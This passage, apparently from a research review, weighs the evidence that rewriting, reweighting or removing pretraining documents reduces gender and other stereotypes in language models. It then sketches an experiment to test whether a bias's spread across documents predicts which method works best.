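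The pronoun experiments show that rewriting can reduce a gender stereotype during pretraining. There is much less evidence for reweighting, since the source-criticism study adjusted word vectors and the DRO study only fine-tuned existing models. Researchers have also rarely checked the effects on groups they did not target. Both pronoun studies measured only gender bias, and Gandhi and colleagues reported results only for gender, race and religion, even when they also trained on other categories.

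No one has tested the main claim behind the rule, that the spread of a bias across documents predicts which method will work best. Zheng and colleagues came closest by comparing deletion with swapping on the same corpus, but they trained each model only once and didn't try reweighting. A proper test would apply removal, reweighting and rewriting to two stereotypes, one that depends on a few documents and another that depends on many. If removal did as well as the other methods on the second stereotype, with the same loss of general performance, the rule would be wrong.
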